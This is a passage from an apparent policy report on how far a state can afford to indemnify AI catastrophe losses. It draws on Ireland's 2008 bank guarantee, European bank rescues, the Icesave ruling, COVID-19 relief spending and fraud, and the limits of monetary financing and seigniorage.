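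Raising taxes increases the surplus only up to a point. *A Pyrrhic Victory?* (Acharya, Drechsler and Schnabl, 2014) models bank rescues in an economy where companies invest less as the tax rate rises. Revenue therefore grows, peaks and then falls, a pattern known as the Laffer curve. A heavily indebted government can afford a smaller rescue because it already owes part of the peak revenue to existing creditors. The political limit is probably lower still, since voters may reject the taxes or spending cuts well before revenue peaks.

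The table gives the fiscal limit, as a share of GDP, for nine invented combinations.

| Largest sustainable primary surplus | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of GDP | 400% | 200% | 133% |
| 6% of GDP | 600% | 300% | 200% |
| 8% of GDP | 800% | 400% | 267% |

Nobody knows in advance which combination will apply, because it depends on future growth, interest rates and elections, so the limit is a probability distribution. Fuller models simulate many possible futures, calculate the most debt the state could support in each, and count how often a given debt exceeds it. Debt of 110% of GDP after event B is below the limit in all nine combinations here, while debt of 250% after event C is above it in three. If the combinations are equally likely, the state has a one in three chance of owing more than it can support after event C.

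Lenders charge more interest for that risk, which makes default more likely. Suppose they see a 5% chance each year that the state will default and cost them 40% of their money. Their expected loss is 2% a year, so they want about two points more in interest. That alone would widen the gap from one point to three, where the limit is below 250% of GDP in two of the three rows.

A government might choose to borrow more than its taxes can repay. In the bank-rescue model, this can be the best policy when the banks are deeply in debt and the government already owes a lot. Issuing new bonds without raising taxes to match reduces the value of existing bonds, so their holders pay for part of the rescue. A government that compensated victims this way after event C would shift much of the loss onto pension funds and savers who held its bonds.

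### Valuing a guarantee as an option

Debt ratios leave out a contingent liability until the state has to pay it. In *Contingent Claims Approach to Measuring and Managing Sovereign Credit Risk*, Gray, Merton and Bodie (2007) proposed measuring a state's credit risk with option-pricing methods, which can value the liability before then.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market price falls below that level. A loan guarantee works the same way. If a company owes $80 billion and its assets turn out to be worth $60 billion, the guarantor pays the missing $20 billion. If the assets are worth $80 billion or more, the guarantor pays nothing. With debt B and assets A, the payment is max(B − A, 0), the same as for a put option on the assets with a fixed price of B. A state that guarantees a company's debt has in effect sold this option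 to the company's lenders, often without charging them for it.

The option's value depends heavily on how much the assets fluctuate. Suppose the company's assets are worth $100 billion today, its $80 billion debt is due in a year and the interest rate is 3%. The standard Black-Scholes formula values the guarantee at about $0.9 billion if the assets' annual volatility is 20% and about $5.6 billion if it is 40%, even though the company looks equally solvent in both cases.

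An AI indemnity is closer to a call option, which pays off when a value rises above a fixed level. If L is the loss from a disaster and D is what the developer and its insurers can pay, an unlimited indemnity costs the state max(L − D, 0). If the indemnity is capped at C, the state pays at most C, as if it had also bought a call option that pays off when losses exceed D + C.

A state can record its guarantees on a balance sheet that values everything at market prices. As the guaranteed companies become riskier, the guarantees become a larger liability and the state's net worth falls, even if nobody has made a claim. *Measuring and Analyzing Sovereign Risk with Contingent Claims* (Gapen, Gray and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to 12 emerging-market countries and found that its risk indicators improved significantly on accounting measures and the usual signs of economic vulnerability.

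The method would work less well for AI catastrophes because it relies on market prices. A developer's share price contains some information about the chance of bankruptcy, but shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Their shares would be worthless after either event B or event C, so analysts couldn't use the price to tell a $3 trillion risk from a $45 trillion one. They would have to estimate the size of the worst losses themselves, as a budget office would.

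### What past promises have cost

*The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities* (Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues, 2016) covers more than 200 episodes in 80 countries from 1990 to 2014 in which a government had to pay for a contingent liability. The average cost was 6% of GDP, and the most expensive bank rescues cost as much as 40%. These figures don't subtract money that governments later recovered.

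The average country had such an episode every 12 years, at a cost equivalent to half a percent of GDP a year. For the invented state, that would be $150 billion a year, compared with an expected $8.5 billion for its unlimited AI indemnity. But Brazil had an episode every five or six years, at a cost of 8.3% of GDP, while Canada and Israel had far fewer. Countries with strong public institutions could expect costs about 30% below the average.

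Support for banks made up the largest share of the costs. Legal claims, the closest category to an AI indemnity, also cost about 8% of GDP per event, according to the IMF (2016). Event B, at 10% of GDP, would be a bad but familiar kind of shock by these standards. Event C would cost nearly four times as much, relative to GDP, as the worst case in the dataset, so the data offer little evidence about how lenders would respond.

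The dataset includes only promises that came due, so a government can't use it to estimate how likely a new one is to be called. But Bova and colleagues did find that contingent liabilities tend to fall due together, during periods of low growth and banking crises. An AI disaster large enough to trigger the indemnity might also lead banks, cities and public companies to ask for help. If event B coincided with one other episode of average size, debt would reach 116% of GDP instead of 110%.

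### Bank rescues and the price of government default

The best evidence that a rescue can damage a state's own credit comes from Europe in 2008. Acharya and colleagues studied 36 banks in the euro area, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from January 2007 to April 2011. They used the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. A higher price means investors think default is more likely or want more compensation for bearing the risk.

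Before the 2008 bank rescues, insuring $10,000 of debt for a year cost an average of $64 for bank debt and $14 for government debt. Ireland announced its bank guarantee at the end of September 2008, and almost every other Western European country announced a rescue within a month. During that month, the price of insuring bank debt fell in most countries while the price of insuring government debt rose. Over the following two and a half years, the average price was $184 for bank debt and $112 for government debt.

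After the rescues, the prices of insuring against default by banks and by their governments also began to move together, which they had not done before. A 10% rise in a government's price in a day typically went with a 0.9% rise in the price for its banks. When a government's credit weakens, its guarantee is worth less, and its banks also lose money on the government bonds they hold. By March 2010, the average bank's home country had issued 69% of the European government bonds it held. Insurers that relied on a state's AI backstop and kept their reserves in that state's bonds would be exposed to both losses.

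A recession could have caused both prices to rise, so the study controlled for each bank's share price. Rescues mostly protect a bank's lenders, whereas a recession also hurts its shareholders. If bad economic news explained the link, this control should have mostly removed it, but the estimate barely changed.

The comparison between countries is weaker because it covers only 15. Countries whose banks were in more trouble before the rescues had clearly higher government default premiums by March 2010. An extra 10 percentage points of public debt was associated with a premium about 13% higher. The estimate before the rescues was 9%, but both figures were uncertain enough that the difference could easily be chance.

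The price of insuring government debt was low and hardly moved until governments rescued the banks, even though bank default premiums had been climbing for more than a year and investors could have guessed that governments would step in. This is perhaps the most worrying finding for a state considering an AI indemnity. If its borrowing costs stayed low after it signed, that would be weak evidence that it could afford to pay.

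### How rating agencies count the promise

Rating agencies consider contingent liabilities when they judge how likely a state is to repay its debts. S&P's *How We Rate Sovereigns* (2019) includes them in the fiscal assessment, along with deficits, debt and access to funding. S&P's *Sovereign Rating Methodology* (2014) has an appendix on how analysts place a state in a contingent-liability category. Because these categories are broad, doubling the ceiling on an AI indemnity from $100 billion to $200 billion might not change the category for a state as large as the United States.

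The agencies' formulas only give a starting point, which a committee can adjust. Analysts have decades of experience with bank rescues but none with AI disasters, so the committee's judgment would probably matter more than the formula. The formula may also capture rare disasters poorly. Moody's current methodology, *Sovereigns*, measures the volatility of a country's growth by the median absolute deviation, whereas the previous edition used the standard deviation. A single terrible year can greatly increase the standard deviation but barely changes the median absolute deviation. The newer measure makes sense for comparing ordinary economies, but it gives less weight to the kind of year that would trigger an AI indemnity.

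All three major agencies rate the United States one level below the top, with a stable outlook. S&P affirmed its AA+ rating in June 2026 and said it could lower the rating within two years if deficits grew (MacKenzie 2026, *S&P keeps US sovereign rating at AA+ with stable outlook, resilient economy*). Fitch affirmed the same rating in August, and Moody's affirmed its equivalent, Aa1, in November.

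Moody's already counts AI as a source of growth. It expects the largest cloud companies to raise their investment from $785 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, or 2.9% of US GDP, according to Interfax's *Moody's оставило рейтинг США на уровне Aa1 со "стабильным" прогнозом* (2026). Much of that investment could disappear after an AI disaster, as Trout and colleagues warned.

### When a crisis makes borrowing cheaper

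For a few states, a disaster could lower borrowing costs. Frightened investors sell shares and company bonds and buy assets they expect to keep their value, which for many means US Treasury debt. Treasury yields fell in late 2008 even as the deficit grew. Fitch mentioned the dollar's position as the leading reserve currency when it affirmed the US rating in August (The Business Times, *Fitch keeps United States at ‘AA+’, cites economic resilience amid fiscal risks*, 2026), and Moody's gave a similar reason in November.

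A lower borrowing rate could offset much of the interest cost of event B. Suppose the invented state normally borrows at 3% and has to replace $10 trillion of old bonds within a year. If its rate falls by half a percentage point, the $3 trillion for victims costs $75 billion a year in interest, but the state saves $50 billion a year on the replaced bonds, so the net cost is $25 billion. If its rate rises by one point, the new debt costs $120 billion a year and the replaced bonds cost an extra $100 billion, for a total of $220 billion, almost nine times as much.

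The 2026 war with Iran is a recent example of yields rising in a crisis. In February, CBO expected the 10-year Treasury yield to average 4.1% in 2026. The war then raised oil prices, and by October the yield was above 5%. Large deficits may have contributed, but investors who expect inflation have a good reason to avoid bonds that pay fixed amounts. An AI-enabled attack on the power grid could have a similar effect by making goods scarce. If a disaster mainly scared investors away from AI companies, Treasury yields would be more likely to fall, as they did in 2008.

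Investors also have to believe that the government itself is safe. European default premiums in 2008 suggest that this belief can weaken quickly once a government takes on other people's losses. But these premiums measure only default risk, so some of those governments may still have borrowed more cheaply as general interest rates fell.

The amount of new debt matters too. After event B, the state would sell bonds worth a tenth of its existing debt, and investors looking for safe assets could plausibly buy them. After event C, it would have to sell $45 trillion of bonds, one and a half times its existing debt, to investors who had just lost much of their wealth. The central bank could buy some of them with new money, within limits that a later section covers.

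## Ireland's 2008 bank guarantee

Early on 30 September 2008, the Irish government promised to guarantee for two years almost everything six Irish banks owed. The debts came to about twice the country's annual GDP. Ministers thought they would probably never have to pay, because the central bank and the financial regulator had told them that all six banks were solvent. By November 2010 the banks had needed tens of billions of euros of public money, and the state could no longer borrow from investors at a rate it could afford.

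Three official investigations reconstructed the decision. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), requested by the finance minister, examined the central bank and the regulator. *Misjudging Risk* (Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, 2011), often called the Nyberg report, also covered the banks. *Findings and Recommendations* (Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, 2016) presented the conclusions of a parliamentary inquiry. All three investigations had to rely heavily on people's memories, because the prime minister's department kept no minutes that night.

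### The night of 29 September

Irish banks had lent heavily against property and funded these loans partly with short-term borrowing from other banks and investors. That funding shrank from August 2007 and almost disappeared after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Anglo Irish Bank, the third-largest Irish-controlled bank, was in the most trouble. Its shares closed at €4.28 on Friday 26 September and at €2.30 the following Monday, and officials concluded that it could not survive another day.

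That evening, the heads of Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) went to see the prime minister, Brian Cowen, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan. They asked the state to issue a general guarantee and to nationalize Anglo, whose reputation was damaging theirs. The government gave them the guarantee but did not nationalize Anglo. The guarantee also covered Irish Life & Permanent, EBS and the Irish Nationwide Building Society (INBS).

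The European Central Bank (ECB) had made clear that no joint European rescue was coming and that Ireland should not let a bank fail. According to EUobserver, ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet had called Lenihan over the weekend and told him, "you must save your banks at all costs."

The investigators disagree about how much time the government had. The Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland thought at least one bank was likely to default the next morning. The Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis found that the central bank had arranged enough support for every bank to open on 30 September without defaulting, although its governor still strongly favored a guarantee. If the committee is right, ministers could have delayed the decision by at least a day.

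### How much the state guaranteed

The table gives the finance department's breakdown of the guaranteed debts on 30 September 2008, as the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland published it. The last column refers to the central bank's draft announcement, prepared earlier that night, of a guarantee lasting only six months.

| Type of debt | Amount | Share of total | In the central bank's draft? |
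|---|---|---|---|
| Customer deposits | €173.2 billion | 46% | Yes |
| Senior unsecured bonds and similar debt | €124.2 billion | 33% | No |
| Deposits from other banks | €49.1 billion | 13% | Yes |
| Covered bonds, which are backed by specific assets | €15.8 billion | 4% | No |
| Dated subordinated debt | €12.2 billion | 3% | No |
| Other | €0.7 billion | Less than 1% | No |

These add up to €375 billion. Press accounts usually give €440 billion, and Honohan and colleagues mention an estimate of over €400 billion. None of these sources reconciles the figures. The €375 billion figure is the best one to use because it has a date and a breakdown. Irish GDP in 2008 was a little under €190 billion, so even €440 billion was less than two and a half times GDP, not three times the size of the economy as EUobserver says.

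The most surprising item is subordinated debt, whose holders accept more risk in return for more interest and are supposed to lose money before depositors and senior bondholders do. As far as Honohan and colleagues could determine, no other government covered such debt during the crisis. They also objected to the inclusion of existing long-term bonds. Unlike a depositor, who can withdraw money overnight, the owner of a bond due in 2012 has to wait for repayment, so guaranteeing that bond does nothing to stop a run.

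One argument for covering subordinated debt was that many of its owners also held Irish government bonds, so excluding it could hurt Ireland's debt rating. Honohan's team found this unconvincing because a government that guarantees other issuers' bonds makes its own less safe.

The central bank's narrower draft would have covered about €222 billion. That is €153 billion less, but still more than the country's GDP.

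### What ministers knew about the banks

In February 2008, finance department officials warned in a presentation that an open-ended guarantee would expose the state to "the risk of significant cost" and should not be among its tools. They allowed an exception only if the whole financial system was at risk of collapse, which ministers thought was the case in September.

The government had little reliable information about the banks' losses. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the full report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, quotes a January 2008 memorandum to the government that described the banking system as "strong, liquid and well capitalised." The agency that managed the national debt was less confident and had stopped placing public money with Irish banks in August 2007. Cowen, then finance minister, ordered it to start again that December.

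Nobody commissioned an in-depth independent examination of the banks before September 2008. On the night of the guarantee, the authorities thought a large payout unlikely and, according to Honohan and colleagues, did not try to estimate one. The government's advisers at Merrill Lynch warned that such a large contingent liability would probably raise the state's borrowing costs, but they also called the banks profitable and well capitalized. The word "solvent" was removed from the final announcement.

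Even a crude estimate of the possible losses would have been alarming. The accounting firm PwC, which examined the banks' loans that autumn, counted €159 billion of lending backed by property. Every 10% lost on those loans would cost about €16 billion, or more than 8% of GDP.

### From relief to rescue

The guarantee worked at first. Money flowed back into the Irish banks, and Anglo did not need the emergency credit that AIB and Bank of Ireland had offered it. Some of the money came from competitors. British-owned Ulster Bank, which the guarantee did not cover, lost billions of euros in deposits within weeks. Six other EU countries announced blanket deposit guarantees within ten days.

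The government could in theory have narrowed its promise before the formal scheme took effect on 24 October, but depositors had already moved billions because of the announcement. Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official, told the inquiry that by then the state was past "the no return point."

The relief lasted about three months. By January 2009 the guarantee was "just about" working, according to the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis' *Post-Guarantee Developments*. The government nationalized Anglo that month, partly to stop deposits from leaving. But the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland found that nationalization seems to have set off larger withdrawals from all the guaranteed banks than they had suffered before the guarantee. The state's promise had not changed since October, but the commission noted that investors had begun to doubt the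 state's own credit, and with it the value of the guarantee.

Estimates of the losses kept rising. In the harsher of PwC's two scenarios from late 2008, the banks would lose about €32 billion on their loans. The state eventually put €64.2 billion into them, about a third of 2008 GDP. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the capital also had to leave the banks with a cushion after their losses, but the gap is still very large. PwC had relied on the banks' own accounts and on official forecasts that GDP would shrink by 1% in 2009, when it actually shrank by about 7%.

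The guarantee also made it harder to limit the damage, because if the state had closed or liquidated a bank, it would have had to pay that bank's guaranteed creditors immediately. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the central bank in 2009, told the inquiry that the country spent two years in "suspended animation."

The two-year guarantee expired in September 2010. The banks had arranged much of their borrowing to mature before then, so a large amount fell due at about the same time, and many lenders did not renew it. A later scheme guaranteed new borrowing, but by then a promise from the Irish state was worth much less. The banks replaced the lost funding with loans from the ECB and emergency loans from the Irish central bank. On 30 September the government announced that Anglo Irish Bank alone would cost at least €29 billion.

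In October, French and German leaders meeting at Deauville agreed that private lenders should share the losses in future rescues of euro-area states, which pushed Irish bond yields higher. On 19 November, the ECB wrote to Lenihan threatening to stop the emergency loans to Irish banks unless Ireland entered a rescue program. Ireland agreed to one later that month. The program was worth €85 billion, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2021), including €17.5 billion of Ireland's own money.

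The government's deficit for 2010 was about 32% of GDP, and roughly 20 points of that went to the banks. Public debt rose from about a quarter of GDP in 2007 to about 120% in 2012. The bank rescue explains less than half of that increase. Most of the rest came from the recession and the loss of tax revenue from property, which would have put heavy pressure on the budget even without a guarantee.

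The state later recovered more than it put into Bank of Ireland and most of what it put into AIB. It lost nearly all of the roughly €35 billion it put into Anglo and INBS.

### Whether bondholders should have lost money

Honohan told the parliamentary inquiry that Lenihan had wanted to nationalize Anglo and INBS in September 2008 and impose losses on junior (subordinated) bondholders, but had been overruled, The Journal reported. Many of these bondholders still lost money when banks bought back their debt for less than its face value. By May 2010, subordinated bondholders in the three largest banks had lost €5.1 billion this way.

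Senior bondholders did much better. IMF staff and the Irish government both favored imposing losses on them in the autumn 2010 talks, but the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis found that Ireland would have got no program if it had done so. In March 2011 the debt agency proposed recovering €9.1 billion from bondholders of the six banks, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report*. The agency advised that bond prices already reflected such a loss. The committee found that the government dropped the idea under an explicit threat to withdraw the emergency loans, and that the ECB's position helped to inappropriately place banking debts on Irish citizens.

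The ECB did not take part in the inquiry, so the committee heard only one side in full. An ECB spokesman said after publication that the ECB had always been transparent about its role (The Irish Times' *Banking inquiry*). The ECB had some reason to worry that losses in Ireland would frighten lenders to banks elsewhere in Europe. But this means Irish taxpayers were paying partly to protect other countries, which lent Ireland money rather than sharing the cost.

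The €9.1 billion would have covered only about a seventh of what the state put into the banks. The government could probably have saved more by acting earlier, because by March 2011 the banks had been repaying guaranteed bonds in full for two and a half years.

### Did the guarantee prevent a collapse?

Honohan and colleagues argue that if Anglo had failed without any protection for the other banks, the main banks would probably have run out of cash within days, leaving businesses unable to pay wages or suppliers. They put the likely social and economic cost at tens of billions of euros, on top of the recession that happened anyway, though they acknowledge that it cannot be calculated. Given what the authorities believed about solvency, they conclude that a guarantee was probably the best available choice.

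The authorities were responsible for knowing whether the banks were solvent, which weakens this defense. Honohan's team accept that, with hindsight, the state might have paid less by guaranteeing every bank except Anglo. They add that excluding Anglo would have angered other governments, raised Ireland's borrowing costs and imposed arbitrary losses on Anglo's creditors, including other banks.

The Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland would have preferred ministers to consider more seriously using emergency loans to keep the banks going until the weekend. They could then have examined the worst banks and perhaps waited for a European plan, which emerged within two weeks. But the commission doubted that better preparation would have reduced the final bill by much. Most of the losses came from loans the banks had already made, and the guarantee mainly determined who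 would bear those losses.

Ireland probably had to protect depositors that week. The case for protecting existing bondholders is weak, because they could not have joined a run. By guaranteeing their bonds, the state gave up its best chance of making them share the cost.

### Iceland and the Icesave ruling

Iceland's three main banks had grown twentyfold in seven years, and their losses relative to GDP were almost ten times those of Ireland's banks. The government could never realistically have guaranteed all their debts. When the banks failed in October 2008, it moved domestic deposits into new banks and left most foreign creditors with claims on the old ones.

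Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three largest banks, had taken deposits in Britain and the Netherlands through an online brand called Icesave. The British and Dutch governments compensated their own savers and asked Iceland to repay the minimum cover that European rules required, about €20,000 per depositor. The total was roughly €4 billion, about two-fifths of Iceland's GDP. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011.

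The dispute went to the EFTA Court, which hears cases about European single-market rules for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In January 2013 the court ruled for Iceland, holding that the directive then in force required a state to set up a deposit insurance scheme, but not to pay depositors itself if the scheme ran out of money in a systemic crisis. Landsbanki's estate eventually repaid the deposit claims in full, so the British and Dutch governments got their money back.

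Ireland could not have used the same defense after 30 September 2008, because it had legally promised to pay. Its banks also depended on the ECB for funding, while Iceland had its own currency and restricted money leaving the country. Iceland still needed an IMF loan and went through a deep recession.

The Icesave ruling has a fairly direct parallel in AI compensation. If a law requires developers to fund an industry pool but does not specify who pays once the pool is empty, a court could well read it as the EFTA Court read the directive, and find that the state owes victims nothing more. Drafters who want a state backstop, or want to rule one out, should say so in the statute.

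### What carries over to an AI indemnity

A bank guarantee can prevent some of the losses it covers. If depositors believe it, they leave their money in the bank, which then doesn't have to sell assets in a hurry, and the state may pay nothing. Confidence in a promise of compensation after an AI disaster can't prevent physical damage, such as the destruction of transformers in an attack on the power grid.

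Some of the later economic damage, such as the retreat of insurers and investors that Trout and colleagues fear, does resemble a run. A believable backstop might persuade some insurers and investors to stay. As in Ireland, though, it would help only while people thought the state could afford it, and they would start to doubt that in a catastrophe.

The headline amounts are also hard to compare. Ireland guaranteed debts of about 200% of GDP, more than the 150% that the invented state would owe after event C. But the Irish banks had loans and other assets to set against those debts, so the state had to put in only about a third of GDP, and it later recovered part of that by selling shares. The $45 trillion in event C is all loss, and a bankrupt AI developer would leave little to sell. Ireland's actual cost was between event B, at 10% of GDP, and event C, and together with the recession it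 was enough to shut Ireland out of the bond market.

An agency that insured AI developers would probably also lack good information. Irish officials depended on a regulator that depended on the banks, and the agency would learn about many of the risks from the developers. But if it wrote the indemnity before a disaster, it could demand inspections first and take months to decide whom to cover. Ireland decided overnight, and its guarantee included €12.2 billion of debt whose owners had been paid to take the risk. The equivalent mistake in an AI indemnity would be wording that lets a developer's lenders recover their losses from money meant for the injured.

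## How much a state can pay quickly, and the limits of creating money

In 2010 Ireland owed debts in euros, which it could not create on its own authority. The United States, Britain and Japan borrow in currencies they issue themselves, so they need not run out of money in that way. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence of how much such states can pay quickly, and the inflation that followed is evidence that doing so can raise prices.

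### What governments spent on COVID-19

The IMF's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) covers measures that governments announced or took by 27 September 2021. It lists spending and forgone revenue separately from loans, guarantees and purchases of company shares, which may cost much less than their face value. The percentages below come from the country tables in the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2021).

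| Country | Spending and forgone revenue, share of GDP | Loans, guarantees and share purchases, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Germany | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Italy | 10.9% | 35.3% |
| France | 9.6% | 15.2% |

The United States provided $5.3 trillion through spending and forgone revenue, and offered only $510 billion in loans, guarantees and similar support. Italy's total looks larger than America's, but most of it was guarantees, and only about a quarter of the announced amount had become contracts. The IMF warns against comparing countries on these figures, partly because they leave out benefits that rise automatically in a recession, which vary by country.

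Governments worldwide had provided nearly $14 trillion in pandemic support by January 2021, according to the IMF's *Government Support Is Vital as Countries Race to Vaccinate* (2021). About $7.8 trillion of that was spending and forgone revenue. By mid-March, spending and forgone revenue had grown to $10 trillion, while loans, guarantees and capital injections stayed at about $6 trillion, the journalist David Lawder reported. The IMF put the total at $16.9 trillion in October 2021.

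Totals for US pandemic relief vary with what they include. CBO's *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) estimated that four laws passed in March and April 2020 would add about $2.4 trillion to deficits over a decade. CBO's *The Budgetary Effects of Major Laws* (2021) estimated that two later laws would add another $2.7 trillion, for a total of $5.1 trillion. GAO's *COVID-19* (2025) gives a lower total, $4.65 trillion, because it subtracts money that Congress later cancelled and omits some tax relief. The Tax Policy Center counts about $5.6 trillion.

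For an AI indemnity, how fast the state must pay matters as much as the total. CBO expected the pandemic laws of spring 2020 to add $2.3 trillion to the deficit by the end of that September, or about 11% of GDP in roughly six months (CBO's *The Effects of Pandemic-Related Legislation on Output*). The invented state's three disasters compare as follows.

| | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
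| Loss as a share of GDP | 0.3% | 10% | 150% |
| Loss compared with US pandemic spending and forgone revenue | About 1% | About 40% | Almost 600% |
| Time to pay at the pace of mid-2020 | Under a week | Five and a half months | Almost seven years |

Event B therefore looks affordable for a state with America's credit, even if victims need the money within a year. But borrowing was unusually cheap in 2020, when the 10-year Treasury yield spent most of the year below 1%. Borrowing for event B would cost $30 billion a year in interest at 1%, and $150 billion at the 5% the Treasury pays now. The pandemic also didn't destroy power stations, factories and houses, as an AI catastrophe might.

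### Getting the money to the right people

The US government paid fastest when it already knew whom to pay. The IRS sent its first direct payments to households 15 days after the CARES Act became law in March 2020, while a similar program in 2008 had taken about ten weeks to start. By the end of May 2020, the IRS had issued 160 million payments worth $269 billion, three-quarters of them by direct deposit (Congressional Research Service, *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)*, 2020). It took much longer to reach everyone else. Brookings (2021) found that the government needed almost four months to make 90% of the payments, and that one in 20 eligible people had received nothing after six months. In the next round, which Congress approved in December 2020, the government reached 90% in under three weeks.

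Unemployment benefits were slower because states had to process claims. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) found that, after the CARES Act passed, states took an average of 25 days to make a first payment of a weekly supplement to existing benefits, 38 days for a new program for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, and 50 days for extended benefits. The inspectors blamed old computer systems, too few staff, and late and unclear federal guidance.

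Fraud followed a similar pattern. Direct payments to households came to $931 billion by the end of 2021, including advance payments of a child tax credit. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022) cites a September 2020 estimate that around 2% of relief checks were paid wrongly. For unemployment benefits, GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) puts fraud alone at between $100 billion and $135 billion. That is 11% to 15% of the total paid, which the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimates at $872.5 billion.

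Improper payments are a wider category that includes honest mistakes and payments officials can't verify. The inspector general testified in 2023 that improper payments in unemployment programs came to at least $191 billion (AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Data Continue to Amaze*). The new program had an improper payment rate of 35.9%, but only 17 percentage points of that were known overpayments. AEI explains that most of the rest were payments officials could not confirm as valid.

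The Small Business Administration paid out a further $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans. These made up 33% of one emergency loan program and 8% of another, according to Good Morning America. To save time, officials had let applicants vouch for their own eligibility. By the end of 2023, GAO reports, forfeitures had recovered only a little over $1 billion, and courts had ordered another $882 million in restitution.

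Claims after an AI disaster would resemble unemployment benefits more than household payments, because an agency would have to establish who each claimant is, whether the AI system caused the harm and how much the loss was worth. If fraud took 11% to 15% of a payment capped at $200 billion, real victims would lose $22 billion to $30 billion. The agency could instead use tax records to pay everyone in the affected area a modest sum immediately, then examine larger claims slowly. Some people would get money they didn't need, but hardly anyone would have to wait months for money to pay rent.

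### How the Treasury raised the money

The federal deficit rose from $984 billion in fiscal 2019 to $3.1 trillion in fiscal 2020. The Treasury borrowed more than that because nobody knew how quickly the pandemic relief would go out. It raised $3.8 trillion and built up more than $1 trillion in cash, according to GAO's *Federal Debt Management* (2021). At first it relied on short-term bills, which it could sell quickly. Between mid-March and the end of September 2020, it issued 116 "cash management bills" to cover immediate needs, according to GAO.

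The Treasury then relied more on longer-term debt. By March 2022, Treasury borrowing had grown by more than $6 trillion in two years, with notes lasting two to ten years accounting for 53% of the increase and bills for 24% (Peter G. Peterson Foundation, *What Role Has Federal Debt Played in the Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, 2022).

The Treasury market had come close to breaking down before most of this borrowing began. Investors usually buy Treasury bonds when share prices fall. But between 9 and 18 March 2020, the 10-year yield rose by 0.64 percentage points while shares kept falling, because mutual funds and other investors sold their bonds to get cash. GAO reports that bond prices fell and trading costs rose.

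Vissing-Jorgensen, in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve*, tested whether the Federal Reserve's purchases ended the jump in Treasury yields. It announced large purchases on 15 March, but yields kept rising and began to fall only on 19 March, the day it sharply increased its actual buying. It bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries that quarter, more than in any of its three bond-buying programs after the 2008 crisis (BIS's *Bond markets and central banks*). Vissing-Jorgensen found that neither fear of default nor expected inflation explained the jump. Sellers needed cash, and the Federal Reserve could supply as much as they wanted.

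A scramble for cash after an AI disaster could cause the same trouble, even for a state with good credit, and a central bank could stop it in the same way. In Event C, however, the state would have promised $45 trillion, and investors selling its bonds would have good reason to doubt that it could pay. They wouldn't buy the bonds back once the panic ended, so the central bank might have to hold them indefinitely.

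The Federal Reserve kept buying Treasuries after March 2020, and by the middle of 2022 its holdings had grown by more than $3 trillion, equal to roughly half of the government's extra borrowing.

### What a central bank creates

Monetary financing means paying a government's bills with new central bank money that the government never has to repay. Suppose the invented state pays a victim $100,000 this way. The central bank adds $100,000 to the reserves of the victim's bank (the balance that bank holds at the central bank), and the victim's bank adds the same amount to the victim's account.

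After event B, banks would hold $3 trillion of extra reserves. One bank can pass its reserves to another by lending or buying something, but banks as a group can't get rid of them that way. If reserves earned nothing, banks would compete to lend them overnight, and the overnight interest rate would fall toward zero. A central bank that wants the rate at 3%, to keep inflation down, can hold it there by paying 3% on reserves. The state has then in effect borrowed $3 trillion from the banks at the overnight rate, and the interest costs $90 billion a year, the same as if it had sold $3 trillion of bonds at 3%.

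Reserves never fall due, so the state doesn't have to replace them by auctioning new debt, which could fail to sell. But the interest rate on all of them changes at once. If the central bank had to raise its rate to 6% to fight inflation, the yearly interest cost for event B would immediately double to $180 billion, whereas a 10-year bond would keep its old rate.

Rising interest rates caused losses at central banks in 2022. The Federal Reserve had bought bonds when rates were low, and as it raised rates, the interest it paid on reserves rose above its income from the bonds. It stopped sending profits to the Treasury and built up losses of more than $200 billion, which it will cover from future profits.

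In 2009 the British Treasury made a promise much like the ones in this report when it agreed to indemnify the Bank of England, with no fixed ceiling, for any loss on its bond purchases. The indemnity looked profitable for over a decade, and the Bank had sent the Treasury about £124 billion by September 2022. Since then, taxpayers have been covering the Bank's losses.

A central bank could force banks to hold the reserves without interest, which would work like a tax on banking. The state would save $90 billion a year after event B, but the banks would lose that money and would probably recover much of it from depositors and borrowers.

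### How much revenue new money can raise

Seigniorage is the revenue a state gets by issuing money that pays no interest, which now mostly means notes and coins. As prices rise, people need more currency to buy the same things, and the state can issue it at almost no cost. But inflation also erodes the value of the currency people hold, so they keep less of it.

In a model that the economist Phillip Cagan used to study hyperinflations in 1956, the currency people hold, measured in goods, falls exponentially as expected inflation rises. If m₀ is what they would hold at stable prices, π is the continuous rate of inflation and α is their sensitivity to it, then in an economy that isn't growing:

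Seigniorage = π × m₀ × e^(−απ)

Revenue peaks when π equals 1/α. Suppose α is 2 and people in the invented state would hold currency worth 10% of GDP if prices were stable.

| Annual rise in prices | Currency held, share of GDP | Seigniorage, share of GDP | Seigniorage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 0.4% | $133 billion |
| 20% | 6.9% | 1.3% | $380 billion |
| 65% | 3.7% | 1.8% | $552 billion |
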